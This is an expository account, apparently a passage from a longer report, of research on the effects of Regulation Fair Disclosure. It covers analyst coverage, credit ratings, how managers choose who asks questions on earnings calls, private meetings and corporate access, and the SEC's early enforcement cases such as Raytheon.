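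The estimate is uncertain because researchers cannot observe the return that investors require and have to infer it from share prices, which were exceptionally volatile in these years. Brokers also had another reason to drop small companies, since covering a small technology company no longer brought in underwriting work once the boom in share offerings ended. Gomes and colleagues found that companies with more intangible assets, such as software and patents, suffered more, and suggested that managers find it easier to explain a complicated business in a conversation than in a press release. But technology companies have many intangible assets, so the end of the boom would produce the same pattern.

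Large companies gained analysts while small ones lost them. A general cut in research budgets would not explain this pattern, but brokers short of money might have moved their remaining analysts to the large companies whose shares generate the most trading commissions. It would help to know whether small foreign companies, which the rule exempted, lost analysts at the same rate.

*The Impact of Regulation Fair Disclosure* used trading costs to measure the advantage of better-informed traders. A dealer who fears that a customer knows more than he does protects himself by buying at a lower price and selling at a higher one. After the rule, this protection cost investors less around earnings announcements, and the cost fell most for smaller and less traded companies.

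This need not contradict Gomes and colleagues. If two investors out of a hundred used to know about a small company's lost order, the rest were at a disadvantage. If nobody knows about it now, the dealer has less reason to worry about better-informed investors, but the share price no longer reflects the lost order. Trading in small companies' shares became fairer, but investors probably knew less.

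### Credit rating agencies

The SEC's exclusion for credit rating agencies allowed another test of the rule. If companies had stopped giving private information to analysts but kept giving it to the agencies, the agencies' announcements should have become more valuable to investors.

Jorion, Liu and Shi (2005), in *Informational Effects of Regulation FD*, found that share prices responded much more strongly to both downgrades and upgrades of a company's credit rating after the rule took effect.

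The agencies may have learned no more than before. In a hypothetical example, an agency privately learns that a company has lost a customer, which makes its shares worth 5% less. The agency cuts the rating on the same day in both cases.

| | Fall before the rating change | Fall on the rating change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule, analysts hear hints | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| After the rule, analysts hear nothing | 0% | 5% | 5% |

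The agency has the same information in both rows, but in the second no investor has it before the downgrade. Jorion and colleagues' result is therefore evidence about analysts as much as about agencies. It suggests that investors had been getting some of this information early, through analysts or the funds that spoke to managers, and then stopped getting it early.

The period was unusual for credit ratings too. Enron and WorldCom both collapsed within two years of the rule, and many other companies defaulted. A downgrade matters more to shareholders when the company is close to default, so price reactions to downgrades might have grown without the rule. This explanation works less well for upgrades. General market turbulence should have enlarged price reactions to both ratings and analysts' reports, so it does not explain why reactions to ratings grew while, in Gintschel and Markov's work,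 reactions to analysts' reports shrank.

The agencies were not independent of the companies they rated, because companies generally paid for their own ratings. This gave the agencies a commercial reason to please managers, whatever those managers told them in private. Stronger price reactions show that rating changes gave investors new information, but not that the agencies were willing to announce bad news promptly or that their ratings were as low as they should have been.

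The SEC removed the exclusion for credit rating agencies in 2010, but Gibson Dunn had advised that companies could go on dealing with registered agencies as before. If the effect did not reverse after 2010, researchers could therefore infer little about the value of private access.

### The verdict of the 2013 review

Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson (2013), in *Regulation FD*, reviewed the research on whether the rule had achieved its aims. They concluded that it had removed the information advantage of favoured investors and analysts, and that investors in the average company were no worse informed. Some companies had increased their public disclosure, but small and high-technology companies had suffered a "chilling effect", and less information about them was available in total.

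Evidence from the period just after the rule gives good support to the first conclusion. Analysts' reports moved prices less, credit ratings moved them more, and trading around earnings announcements became less costly for ordinary investors. Other events at about the same time could explain some of these changes, but it is hard to find one that explains all of them.

The conclusion about the average company needs more qualification. Agrawal, Chadha and Chen found that forecasts became less accurate, especially at small companies, and that analysts' disagreement increased over time. Large companies make up most of the stock market's value, so an investor in an index fund probably lost little, but one who specialised in small companies may have lost a lot. The chilling effect is also less certain than the review suggests. *A Re-examination of Information Flow in Financial Markets* found that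 small companies' extra volatility was temporary, and trading costs fell most where the chilling effect should have been worst.

Koch and colleagues also noted continuing research on private meetings, where selected analysts and investors still seemed to gather immaterial details and combine them into a fuller picture of a company. Even the ban on selectively disclosing material information may have worked less consistently than their verdict implies. According to *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts*, analysts' reports became more informative after the SEC lost a 2005 court case against the software company Siebel Systems, especially when the analysts had met managers privately, and this effect faded when the agency resumed enforcement in 2009.

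## After 2000: who asks questions on earnings calls

Private conversations between managers and analysts leave no public record, so Chen and Matsumoto had to infer an analyst's access from her forecasts. Transcripts of earnings calls show part of that access directly, because managers choose which analysts may speak.

### Why a public question is worth having

In the earlier example, an analyst of a pump maker knew how much each factory shift produced and earned. Suppose she now asks on the earnings call how many shifts the plant is running, and the finance chief answers "two". Everyone on the call hears him, but only she can quickly use the answer to cut her forecast by 4 cents. Mayew (2008) argued in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls* that a public answer can add to what the asker privately knows, so managers who choose who asks questions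 still have something valuable to give.

The analyst who asks a question also chooses its subject. An analyst who doesn't get a turn has to hope that someone else asks about the plant. Asking has a drawback, though, because the analyst's rivals are listening too, as Bowman and the Securities Industry Association had pointed out.

Cohen, Lou and Malloy tried to measure the benefit of speaking on a call in *Playing Favorites* (2013), a working paper they later extended and published as *Casting Conference Calls*. The published version uses transcripts of 83,685 American earnings calls from 2003 to early 2015. After an analyst spoke on a company's call, her error in forecasting its next quarter's earnings was about 5.4% smaller than her errors for companies on whose calls she had not spoken. That would reduce a typical error of 4 cents to about 3.8 cents.

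Cohen and colleagues also collected 1,774 reports by 637 analysts, 250 of whom had spoken on calls. The speakers' later reports resembled their questions more closely than their earlier reports or other analysts' reports did, which suggests they used the answers. But as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, analysts who get to speak may also have better private access to managers, so the calls may not fully explain the resemblance.

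Basu and Xiang (2020), in *Why Don't Analysts Always Value Earnings Conference Calls?*, unexpectedly found that analysts' forecasts did not become more accurate or agree more closely around calls. They concluded that analysts who already have private information ignore what they might learn from a call. This result is about analysts in general, so a few questioners could still gain a little. Asking a question on a call is probably worth less than a good private conversation.

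### How managers choose the questioners

InterCall, which ran more than 85% of the quarterly calls of the 100 largest American companies, explained to Cohen and colleagues how companies choose who asks questions. Everyone who dials in gives a name and employer. The team hosting the call sees on a screen who is listening and who has asked to speak. That team usually includes the chief executive or finance chief, the head of investor relations, a lawyer and a few other executives. Over a private line, they tell InterCall's operator whom to call on next and when to stop. Listeners hear only the operator announcing the next questioner.

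Mayew studied American calls from 2002 to 2005 and found that analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to ask a question. Analysts who downgraded a company spoke less afterwards than analysts who changed their ratings in other ways, but this was true only of analysts who were not prestigious. Among analysts with favourable recommendations, the prestigious ones spoke more often.

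Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger sample. About ten analysts covered the average company, and fewer than four of them spoke on a call. On a scale where 5 is a strong buy and 1 a strong sell, the average rating over the previous year was 3.75 for analysts who spoke and 3.61 for those who didn't. An analyst's average chance of speaking was 38%. A rating one step higher raised it by about 6 percentage points, and All-Star status raised it by 11.

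Managers in Canada, Britain, France and Japan also called more on favourable analysts, but the effect was smaller, at 1.2 to 2.2 points for a typical difference in ratings. Regulation FD is therefore probably not the only cause of the American pattern. Cohen and colleagues could find no transcripts from before 2003, so it is unknown whether the rule made the pattern stronger. Managers may have begun favouring friendly analysts in public when the rule limited what they could offer in private, or they may always have done so.

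### Calls that came before bad news

Cohen and colleagues were mainly interested in why a company would want friendly questions. They suspected that some managers "cast" their calls, choosing friendly analysts to ask questions, to keep bad news from coming out. They measured casting as the average rating of the analysts who spoke minus the average rating of those who covered the company but did not speak.

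Suppose analysts A, B, C, D and E rate a share 5, 4, 4, 3 and 4. If only A and B speak, the speakers' average rating is 4.5 and the others' is 3.67, a large gap of 0.83. Chance could produce this gap without anyone arranging it. If managers picked two of the five analysts at random, the gap would be 0.83 three times in ten, zero four times in ten, and −0.83 three times in ten. One call is therefore very weak evidence about a company, so the evidence has to come from many calls.

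Across all the American calls, the gap averaged 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.61. The table shows how events differed when the gap was one standard deviation larger.

| Event | Difference from the average |
|---|---|
| Share return around the results discussed on the call | 24% higher |
| Share return around the next quarter's results | 39% lower |
| Company sells new shares in the next quarter | 6% more likely |
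| Insiders sell more shares than they buy in the next quarter | 3% more likely |
| Top executives exercise share options in the next quarter | 2% more likely |
| Top executives receive new share options in the next quarter | 5% less likely |

The evidence fits the suspicion that managers choose friendly analysts to ask questions. Friendly calls were associated with a higher share price at the time and a lower one three months later. During those three months, companies and executives were somewhat more likely to sell shares. Executives who receive stock options benefit from a low share price on the grant date, which usually sets what they will pay for the shares, and grants were less common after friendly calls.

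The effects are modest. Shares rose by an average of 0.40% around results, so a 39% reduction is about 0.16 percentage points, or 6 cents on a $40 share. Cohen and colleagues also tested what an investor could earn from the pattern. Their hypothetical portfolio bought the fifth of companies with the smallest gaps and bet against the fifth with the largest, for five days around the next results. It earned 1.29% a month, or 1.49% after they adjusted for common sources of risk. A simpler version, which held shares for the whole month in which a company was due to report, earned between 0.67% and 0.79%. These returns are before trading costs, which would be high for a portfolio that changed daily.

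The losses did not reverse over the rest of the year, so they seem to have reflected real bad news. Companies with larger gaps were also more likely to restate their earnings later. Cohen and colleagues report that a gap one standard deviation larger went with a 32% higher likelihood of restatement, but the coefficient in their regression seems to imply only about 4%.

Cohen and colleagues also estimated, by counting gaps above 0.6, that between 17% and 22% of companies cast their calls in a given quarter. But if gaps followed a bell curve centred on zero with the same standard deviation, about 16% would exceed 0.6 by chance, compared with the 20% they observed. Companies did favour friendly analysts on average, but this method cannot show how many did so on purpose.

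Their main example is Sealed Air, the maker of Bubble Wrap. Eleven analysts covered it, but on its call of 25 April 2007 it took questions only from a few who rated its stock especially highly. The analysts joked with the chief executive, and one praised his use of the company's cash. Nobody pressed him about the next quarter. Three months later, Sealed Air missed forecasts and reported its first negative free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) following 20 positive quarters. Its shares fell 7%.

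The story illustrates what Cohen and colleagues think happens, but they chose it knowing how it ended. The transcript cannot show whether any critics had asked to speak that day or whether the managers already knew the next quarter would be poor.

### Did critics want to speak?

Critics may be absent from transcripts because they did not ask for a turn. They may have lost interest in the company, as the analysts who downgraded stocks in Chen and Matsumoto's study may have, while analysts who liked it had more to ask. A list of everyone who requested a turn would show whether critics had asked, but neither InterCall nor the companies would give one to Cohen and colleagues, who accept that they cannot prove managers refused anyone.

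They narrowed the possibilities by changing which analysts they compared.

| Comparison within one quarter | Effect of a rating one step higher on the chance of speaking |
|---|---|
| Analysts of the same company | 5.7 points |
| The same, allowing for experience, All-Star status, broker size and underwriting ties | 6.7 points |
| One analyst's different companies | 7.0 points |
| The same, allowing for company size, past returns and other features | 7.2 points |

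Comparing one analyst's companies with each other rules out the possibility that favourable analysts are simply more talkative or diligent. The result also held when Cohen and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between each pair of analyst and company, such as a long friendship with the finance chief. Neither test rules out the possibility that an analyst studies a company harder while she likes it, and so asks more questions in the quarters when her rating is high.

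Some analysts told Cohen and colleagues that dialling in, and asking a question if possible, was a "job-requirement". One recalled a performance review that mentioned a lead analyst's absence from a call. These accounts make it less likely that analysts stay silent on calls out of indifference, though a few conversations are weak evidence about thousands of analysts.

A more useful test uses the 25% to 30% of calls that the operator or a manager closed by saying something like "there are no more questions in the queue". Managers on those calls had presumably turned nobody away. On these calls, a large gap predicted poor returns around the next results only about a third as strongly as on other calls, and the estimated effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

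This result is some evidence against an explanation that doesn't involve favouritism. An analyst who has spotted trouble at a company may stay quiet on the call to hide it from her rivals. Critics' silence would then come before bad news even if managers gave a turn to anyone who wanted one. But those critics would stay quiet on the open calls too, so large gaps should have predicted bad news about equally well on both kinds of call, and they did not. The open calls may differ in other ways, though. For instance, confident managers may be more likely to stay on the line until the queue is empty.

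Cohen and colleagues rely most on timing. They compared each company with itself over time and found that gaps were about 20% larger when the company had exactly met the consensus forecast or beaten it by a cent. Gaps were also larger when more of its profit depended on managers' accounting judgments. Managers have reason to fear awkward questions in such quarters, while critics have no obvious reason to be less interested in asking them.

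The timing argument is weaker for share offerings. Analysts at investment banks have reasons to be friendly when a company is about to raise money, and Feng and McVay found that analysts gave managers' guidance extra weight before offerings. A favourable analyst might therefore ask to speak because her bank wants to work on the offering. That motive would not explain the link with executives' own share sales, but that link is small.

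Mayew found that analysts spoke less on calls after downgrading a company, but prestigious analysts did not. If the others had spoken less because they had lost interest, prestigious analysts should have done the same. The difference is what one would expect if managers were willing to offend an unknown analyst but not one whom large funds follow. However, prestigious analysts may feel obliged to appear on calls whatever they think of the company, so the comparison does not fully separate the two explanations.

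Analysts and managers probably both contribute to unequal participation in earnings calls. Flam, Green and colleagues (2023) studied how often analysts from ethnic minorities take part and found evidence that analysts' and managers' choices both mattered. They examined a different kind of unequal participation, but the same two sets of choices determine who appears in any transcript.

### The tone and order of questions

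If managers call on friendly analysts to avoid trouble, those analysts should ask easier questions. Cohen and colleagues counted positive and negative words using a dictionary designed for financial writing. Analysts who rated a company one step higher used about 3% more positive words in their questions. They treat this result as only suggestive, because word counts are a poor measure of difficulty. "Why are customers taking longer to pay?" contains hardly any negative words but could be a very unwelcome question.

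Asking negative questions also seems to reduce an analyst's chance of speaking on later calls. When the ratio of negative to positive words in her questions doubled, that chance fell by 6%, even with her recommendation held constant. This is stronger evidence of punishment than the link between ratings and turns, because the analyst had wanted to speak at least once. But she may have stopped asking for turns, perhaps because the answers were unhelpful.

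Favourable analysts also speak earlier. Among analysts who got a turn, those who rated the company's stock one step higher spoke about a fifth of a place earlier, and All-Stars spoke about two-thirds of a place earlier. Critics' absence cannot explain this, since everyone in the comparison spoke. But if managers take analysts in the order they request a turn, favourable analysts may speak earlier because they are more eager to ask questions.

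Companies that keep favouring friendly analysts appear to lose analysts as a result. For each additional quarter in a year in which the analysts who spoke on the call rated the company higher than those who did not, the company lost an average of 0.12 analysts the following year. The analysts who left were those who had not spoken. This is consistent with analysts valuing the chance to ask questions, but analysts who were already losing interest would also keep quiet and then drop the company.

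### The Amazon analyst

Colin Gillis of the broker BGC Partners was more sceptical about Amazon than most other analysts, and his price target was below the market price. On 1 May 2013 the Seattle Times published a story headed "Amazon analyst frozen out on company Q&A calls". According to Cohen and colleagues, Gillis said that Amazon's investor relations staff had refused to give him the number to dial for the April call. In July, Amazon missed forecasts of both profit and revenue.

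Cohen and colleagues present this as apparent retribution for his public criticism. They say the negative report and the press interviews came before his exclusion, but both are from early 2014, months after the call. He may well have criticised Amazon earlier, but the remarks they quote cannot have provoked the exclusion. They also give no explanation from Amazon.

The case is still unusual because Gillis said publicly that he wanted to ask questions and could not, which is something transcripts never show. Regulation FD offered him no remedy as long as the public could hear the call.

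### Early questioners and their next jobs

An analyst's place in the question queue may also matter to employers. Cen, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *It's Showtime! Conference Call Participation and Analysts' Career Outcomes*, followed 500 analysts who lost their jobs when 71 brokers closed between 2003 and 2012. Each closure put all of a broker's analysts out of work at once, so losing the job revealed little about any one of them. Within a year, 329 had joined another broker or investment bank, 84 had moved to the buy side, 33 had found other work and 54 had no new job.

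Cen and colleagues counted how often each analyst asked the first or second question on a company's earnings call during the year before she left her job. Analysts who had done so more often were more likely to find a new job than colleagues from the same broker, and they found one faster. This held after controlling for their forecasting record, experience and number of companies covered.

Employers might have wanted these analysts for their connections or for their ability, since managers may call first on the people who understand the business best. The evidence suggests that both mattered. When analysts moved to another broker, the same companies tended to keep calling on them early, so the relationship seems to have belonged to the analyst and not to her old firm. New employers were also more likely to assign an analyst to a company if she had asked early questions on other companies'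 calls in the same industry, which suggests that they valued her knowledge of the industry.

Cen and colleagues also found that early questioners were more likely to combine favourable recommendations with lower earnings forecasts, the pattern that Malmendier and Shanthikumar used to identify deliberate distortion. The pattern was stronger at companies with lower institutional ownership, where fewer professional readers would have noticed it. This is the best sign in the study that an early question can be part of an exchange of favours.

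The 2015 draft concluded that brokers valued connections to a particular company's managers but that buy-side firms did not seem to. A later version, *Do Analysts and their Employers Value Access to Management?* (2016), reports that both valued access. If buy-side firms do value access, an analyst who offends managers could lose job opportunities there as well as at other brokers.

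## After 2000: private contact between managers and analysts

An analyst who doesn't get to ask a question on an earnings call can still phone the company afterwards. Regulation FD permits private conversations as long as managers don't disclose material news, and such conversations remained routine after 2000. *What Are We Meeting For?* (Solomon and Soltes, 2015) cites a 2009 Thomson Reuters survey in which 97% of chief executives of listed companies met investors privately.

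Companies seldom keep full records of these conversations, and they are reluctant to share what they have for fear of legal trouble. Some researchers have instead looked for signs of meetings, such as corporate jet flights. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Private Communication Between Managers and Financial Analysts* (2021) uses taxi journeys in New York City, and concludes that the results cast doubt on whether the rule puts all investors on an equal footing. But journeys can at best suggest that people met, and they don't reveal telephone calls.

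### One company's log

*Private Interaction Between Firm Management and Sell-Side Analysts* (Soltes, 2013) uses one company's log of every private contact between its executives and sell-side analysts from November 2010 to October 2011. The company, which was worth more than $10 billion and listed on the New York Stock Exchange, agreed to keep the log on condition of anonymity. An executive assistant kept it, which made the executives less likely to change their behaviour because of it.

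Of the 75 private contacts in the year, 85% were phone calls. Sixteen of the 27 analysts who published forecasts for the company had at least one contact. Five other analysts, who covered only its competitors, also spoke to its managers. Someone searching public sources would have found only 21% of the contacts, and fewer than 5% by looking only at investor conferences.

The company allowed no private contact in the two weeks before it announced its results. Contact peaked just after each announcement, but 73% of it took place more than 48 hours from any announcement, so managers were helping analysts interpret results only part of the time.

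Soltes estimated how an analyst's chance of a private contact in a given month varied with her circumstances, holding the others constant.

| Circumstance | Change | Chance of contact in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies she covers | From 16 to 23 | Falls from 22% to 10% |
| Years as an analyst | From 7 to 14 | Falls from 34% to 12% |
| Years covering this company | From 2 to 8 | Rises from 11% to 25% |
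| Forecasts issued in the previous quarter | From 4 to 10 | Rises from 17% to 26% |
| Her broker's public profile, in Google results | From 13 million to 60 million | Rises from 19% to 31% |
| Her broker has helped the company raise money | From no to yes | Rises from 13% to 41% |

Newer analysts may have needed more help, but the figures for years of experience are hard to interpret because analysts with long careers have usually also covered the company for longer. When Soltes tested the two separately, the effect of years covering the company was no longer significant.

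Managers talked much more with analysts whose brokers had helped the company raise money, even though the Global Settlement and the rules of 2002 had by then separated analysts from bankers inside the brokers. Soltes suggests that managers may do this to bring these analysts' views closer to the company's own.

All-Stars also got more contact. A buy rating raised an analyst's monthly chance of contact by 27 percentage points compared with a neutral one. A strong buy had no significant effect, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that managers reward praise. Soltes attributes this to the small number of strong buys, but they made up about 30% of the ratings, while the neutral ratings used as the comparison made up only 20%. Managers may see less reason to spend time on an analyst who can't raise their rating any further.

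No analyst in the sample rated the company a sell, so the log has no record of how managers treated analysts who did. But company policy was that managers would not travel with analysts who rated it unfavourably, take part in their events or go on "non-deal road shows" with them. On these tours, an analyst takes managers to visit her clients when the company is not selling new shares.

Soltes thinks some analysts may have raised their ratings to at least neutral to avoid these consequences. If so, an analyst who privately thought "sell" but published "neutral" would appear in the log as one of the moderate analysts whom managers were still willing to see. Chen and Matsumoto faced the same difficulty with analysts who consider a downgrade but never issue it.

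### What the calls were for

If managers had been giving analysts news about earnings, forecasts should have improved after a private contact. Soltes compared 173 forecasts made before a contact to the same analyst's next forecast for the same period. The average error fell from 3.8% of reported earnings to 3.6%, which could easily be chance. The analysts also took an average of 26 days to publish the new forecast, much longer than one would expect if they had just learned something important.

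Analysts published 51 of the new forecasts within a week. The average error fell from 4.0% to 3.4%, a drop of 0.6 cents for a company that earns $1.00 a share, and the change was only weakly significant. The calls may explain little of this gain, because forecasts tend to improve as results approach, and Soltes did not compare these analysts with others who had not spoken to managers. Managers may also have had little to offer, since research he cites found that their own forecasts were more accurate than analysts' only about half the time.

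Six of the analysts' reports gave a private conversation with managers as the main reason for writing and did not coincide with other news. Analysts also reached people who never appeared on the earnings calls. Four of the company's executives took questions in public, but 15 spoke to analysts in private, including its chief risk officer and heads of its regions and product lines. One research director told Soltes that divisional managers were the best source because they knew the details and were less polished.

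Soltes interviewed four such directors, who together supervised more than 800 analysts. All four advised analysts not to ask their best questions on a public call, where competitors would hear them. One added that an analyst who wants managers to keep talking to her should not embarrass them there. Analysts may therefore have been saving their difficult questions for private conversations, which is another possible reason for the mild questions that Cohen and colleagues found in transcripts.

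Analysts who asked a question on the earnings call were also more likely to have private contact with managers within the next two days (42%, compared with 13% for those who did not ask). The difference is significant only at the 10% level, in a sample of 88, but there is no sign that managers made up for an analyst's missed turn on the call by talking to them later.

### What analysts say about private calls

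Soltes warns against generalising from one company's log. For *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (2013), Brown, Call and colleagues e-mailed a survey to 3,341 analysts early that year and received 365 replies (10.9%). They also interviewed 18 of the respondents. Half the sample answered questions about earnings forecasts, and the other half answered matching questions about recommendations.

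Of the analysts surveyed, 53% said they had direct contact at least five times a year with the chief executive or chief financial officer of a typical company they covered, and fewer than 2% said they never did. Analysts rated private phone calls as the most useful form of direct contact, ahead of earnings calls, company visits and conferences. For forecasts, 66% called private calls very useful, and 59% said the same of the question-and-answer session on earnings calls. For recommendations, the figures were 72% and 36%.

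The interviewees said that a finance chief routinely telephones analysts one by one after the public call. They said that managers gave them no information they could trade on, but did clarify points and check that the assumptions in the analysts' earnings models were reasonable. One analyst thought managers used the order of the calls to move the consensus, by first calling the analysts whose valuations they considered too low. If the practice is common, it could weaken the link between favourable ratings and contact, as the strong buys in Soltes's log may have done.

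Analysts also told Brown and colleagues that managers had become more accessible since the first years of Regulation FD, but that the rule had permanently changed how managers talked. Managers were careful, and they were ready to file a public report on Form 8-K if they revealed too much in a private conversation. One brokerage had hired an FBI profiler, who spent four hours teaching analysts and fund managers to notice when an executive was lying or uncomfortable.

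These answers are hard to reconcile with Soltes's finding that forecasts barely improved. Analysts may overrate conversations that mostly reassure them. But a call can also help with a recommendation, or give an analyst something to tell clients, without changing her forecast. The answers come from people who had some reason to care about the subject, and they exclude anyone who had lost access and left the profession.

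Analysts also turn to managers they suspect of misreporting. Of the analysts surveyed, 81% said that if they saw a warning sign that a company was deliberately misstating its accounts, they would very probably ask its managers for more information. While 76% would also look elsewhere, only about one in seven would very probably stop covering the company.

### After a negative report

Brown and colleagues asked analysts how likely various consequences were if an analyst issued a forecast or recommendation well below the consensus. The table gives the share who thought each consequence very likely or very unlikely.

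| Consequence | Low forecast: very likely | Low forecast: very unlikely | Low rating: very likely | Low rating: very unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More credibility with investing clients | 21.4% | 18.1% | 26.6% | 9.0% |
| Loss of access to managers | 16.5% | 33.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% |
| No turn to ask questions on earnings calls | 13.6% | 43.5% | 15.0% | 40.6% |
| Damage to the employer's business with the company | 7.6% | 47.3% | 12.8% | 26.7% |
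| Lower pay | 1.1% | 78.8% | 2.8% | 68.9% |

Greater credibility with clients came first for both ratings and forecasts, which is evidence against the view that analysts can expect only punishment for criticising a company. But its lead over loss of access was small. Among the roughly 180 analysts who answered about ratings, only three or four more thought greater credibility very likely than thought loss of access very likely. For forecasts, Brown and colleagues found no significant difference between the two.

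The same rating can have both consequences. A "sell" rating may earn an analyst a fund manager's respect and lead the company's finance chief to stop returning her calls. Whether she publishes it depends on how much each consequence matters to her, and the survey did not ask analysts to weigh one against the other.

Analysts thought they were more likely to lose access over a low rating than over a low forecast, though the difference was only weakly significant. This agrees with Malmendier and Shanthikumar's point that managers want high ratings but will accept forecasts low enough for their companies to beat.

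Few analysts expected a critical report to cut their pay, but the interviews suggest how it might do so indirectly. One said a company cancelled a road show with him immediately after he lowered his rating. Another said a company he rated a sell would not come to his firm's conference, which would make the conference less valuable to clients who paid heavily for it. Several thought inexperienced analysts were most exposed, because they were less able to produce research without managers' help.

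### Favours given and withdrawn

Survey answers about hypothetical consequences are some way from evidence that relationships change what analysts publish. Two groups of researchers tested this in 2008.

Libby, Hunton, Tan and Seybert ran an experiment in which experienced sell-side analysts forecast a company's earnings early and late in a period. The walk-down from high to low forecasts was stronger when the analysts had a good relationship with managers to protect. Ke and Yu could not separate favours from ability in their data, but ability is a much less likely explanation here because the researchers set the conditions. However, the company was a case on paper, and the analysts, who had no clients or access at risk, may have forecast the way they thought analysts do.

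Westphal and Clement surveyed executives and analysts about the personal and professional favours that executives did for analysts. Executives did more favours when their companies had disappointing results to report, and analysts who received favours were less likely to downgrade. Those who downgraded anyway tended to lose the favours, which discouraged other analysts who knew about it from downgrading. Regulation FD does not cover many of these favours, such as an introduction to another company's chief executive, because it governs only information. Friendship could explain some of the pattern, since executives do favours for people who already think well of them.

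### Brokers that host conferences

When a broker hosts an investor conference, its own analyst often joins managers' meetings with clients, while rival analysts rarely attend. Green and colleagues used this difference to compare analysts with better and worse access to a company. Their sample covers nearly 50,000 recommendation changes and 2,749 conferences that 107 brokers held between 2004 and 2010.

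Share prices moved about 1.1 percentage points more over two days when the conference host's analyst changed her rating than when another analyst did, for both upgrades and downgrades. But host analysts are more often All-Stars and work for larger brokers. After adjusting for such differences, Green and colleagues estimated the gap at a little over 0.4 points, or about 16 cents on a $40 share. It rose to about 0.8 points, or 32 cents, in the quarter after a conference.

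Brokers might invite the companies that their analysts already understand best, which would produce a gap without any help from managers. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the gap was largest in the first few days after a conference and then shrank, although it lasted for at least three quarters. Prices would have later reversed if investors had merely overreacted to a well-connected name, but they did not.

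In the three months after a conference, the host's earnings forecasts were also 5% more accurate than other analysts', about the same gain as Cohen and colleagues found for speaking on an earnings call. Hosting had a larger effect on ratings, which may be why Soltes, who looked only at forecasts, found so little. He also studied only one company, and mostly phone calls, in which analysts cannot see a manager's face.

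In the quarter after a conference, the host brokers' analysts issued 1,329 downgrades and 1,195 upgrades of the companies that had appeared. These figures don't measure how many downgrades the analysts held back, but hosting a company evidently did not stop them from downgrading it. Investors may have reacted strongly to these downgrades because they knew what the analysts were risking.

### Investors who meet managers

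Solomon and Soltes studied the clients' side of these meetings. A medium-sized company listed on the New York Stock Exchange gave them six years of records of more than 900 private meetings with 340 institutional investors. They compared the meetings with changes in the investors' holdings.

In quarters when investors met the company's managers, the share returned 4.2 percentage points more in the following month if their holdings had grown by one standard deviation more. The same investors' trades did not predict returns in quarters without a meeting, so their general skill does not explain the result. But the data cover only one company over 24 quarters, so the large effect could be due to luck.

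Investors might also ask for a meeting when they already know something and want to confirm it. Solomon and Soltes therefore looked separately at conference meetings, whose dates investors did not choose, and found an effect of similar size. Investors could still decide to attend only when they had a reason to.

Hedge funds traded better after meetings, but investment advisers and pension funds did not. Solomon and Soltes argue that if managers had revealed something plainly important, such as a coming takeover, almost everyone in the room could have profited. They think the hedge funds' gains look more like the result of skill in asking questions and interpreting the answers. Their argument is reasonable, although a hedge fund can also act on a tip within hours, while a pension fund may need a committee's approval first.

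### Tips or lawful details

None of these researchers heard the conversations. Park and Soltes (2017) came closest by placing a research associate with investor relations experience inside two companies in 2015 and 2016. The associate recorded more than 1,200 questions that investors asked in private meetings, along with each questioner's background. The questions alone can't show whether a manager broke Regulation FD, because that depends on the answers.

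Several details in the records are evidence against regular tipping. The company that Soltes studied stopped all contact just before results, when a hint would have been most valuable, and the analysts who covered it were slow to change their forecasts. Managers at the company that Solomon and Soltes studied said they took a conservative approach to disclosure and had their general counsel at the meetings. However, a company that shares such records with researchers is probably more careful than most. Analysts who receive tips also have no obvious reason to report the company, so breaches would seldom come to light.

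Most of the findings fit a lawful explanation, in which an investor or analyst combines small details with what she already knows. This explains why hedge funds gained from meetings and pension funds did not, and why hosts' ratings could become more informative without any manager revealing a secret. For this reason, Green and colleagues warn against inferring a breach from their results.

Solomon and Soltes argue that the distinction matters less to outsiders than to lawyers. Even if every manager obeys the rule, investors who get meetings trade better than those who do not, and the SEC set out to reduce that inequality.

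### Access as a service to clients

Private contact with managers would be valuable to brokers even if analysts learned nothing from it, because investors want to meet managers too. In a service the industry calls corporate access, brokers arrange the meetings, book the hotels and sometimes pay for a private jet. At the company in Soltes's log, five analysts arranged such events, which gave 93 investors individual meetings with managers in one year.

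Those five analysts averaged 4.6 private contacts of their own with managers, compared with 1.5 for the other analysts who covered the company. The two groups did not differ significantly on earnings calls. Soltes takes this as a sign that the relationships behind corporate access form in private. But planning a road show requires telephone calls, so the events may have caused some of the extra contact.

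Clients reward access when they vote on how to divide their commissions among brokers. In the survey by Brown and colleagues, 83% of analysts said that these votes were very important to their careers, compared with 37% for the *Institutional Investor* ranking. One said that his firm allocated a quarter of its bonus pool based on the votes. A research director told Soltes that reports had become much alike and that access was now the main way for a broker to stand out.

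Suppose a fund divides $2 million a year in commissions among brokers by staff vote, and analyst D's broker receives 10%, or $200,000. D downgrades a company, and its managers cancel a road show on which they would have met the fund. If the fund's staff then cut the broker's share to 8%, the broker loses $40,000 a year. D's forecasts may remain as accurate as before, in which case Chen and Matsumoto's test would not detect the punishment.

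In Lim's model, an analyst biases her forecast only because managers give her information in return. Corporate access, which managers can grant or refuse as they like under Regulation FD, gives her a separate reason to please them, mainly through her rating.

Since January 2018, European Union rules known as MiFID II have required fund managers to pay for brokers' research separately from trading. Previously, a single commission often covered both. Separate bills make it easier for a fund to see what it spends on research, but companies can still choose which analysts their managers travel with.

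## 2002 to 2026: how the rule was enforced

Only the SEC can enforce Regulation FD, so what managers say in private depends partly on how likely they think the SEC is to act. It brought no cases for the first two years. On 25 November 2002, the SEC (2002) announced four actions. It settled with the defence contractor Raytheon, the software maker Siebel Systems and the internet security company Secure Computing, and it published a report criticising Motorola.

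### The first cases

In February 2001 Raytheon expected to earn 28 cents a share in the first quarter, while analysts' consensus forecast was 31 cents. The company had publicly forecast its earnings for the year but not for the quarter. According to the SEC's *Raytheon Company and Franklyn A. Caine* (2002), Caine, the finance chief, had his staff collect the analysts' earnings models, then telephoned 11 of the 13 analysts one at a time. He told most of them that only a third of the year's earnings would come in the first half, and told some that their figures were "aggressive". When one firm had not cut its forecast a week later, he sent an e-mail: "I notice that you're WAY above that."

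All 11 cut their forecasts. Raytheon then reported 28 cents.

| | Before the call | After the call |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 31 cents | 26 cents |
| Forecasts above 28 cents | 7 of 11 | None |
| Average miss | 2.9 cents | 2.2 cents |

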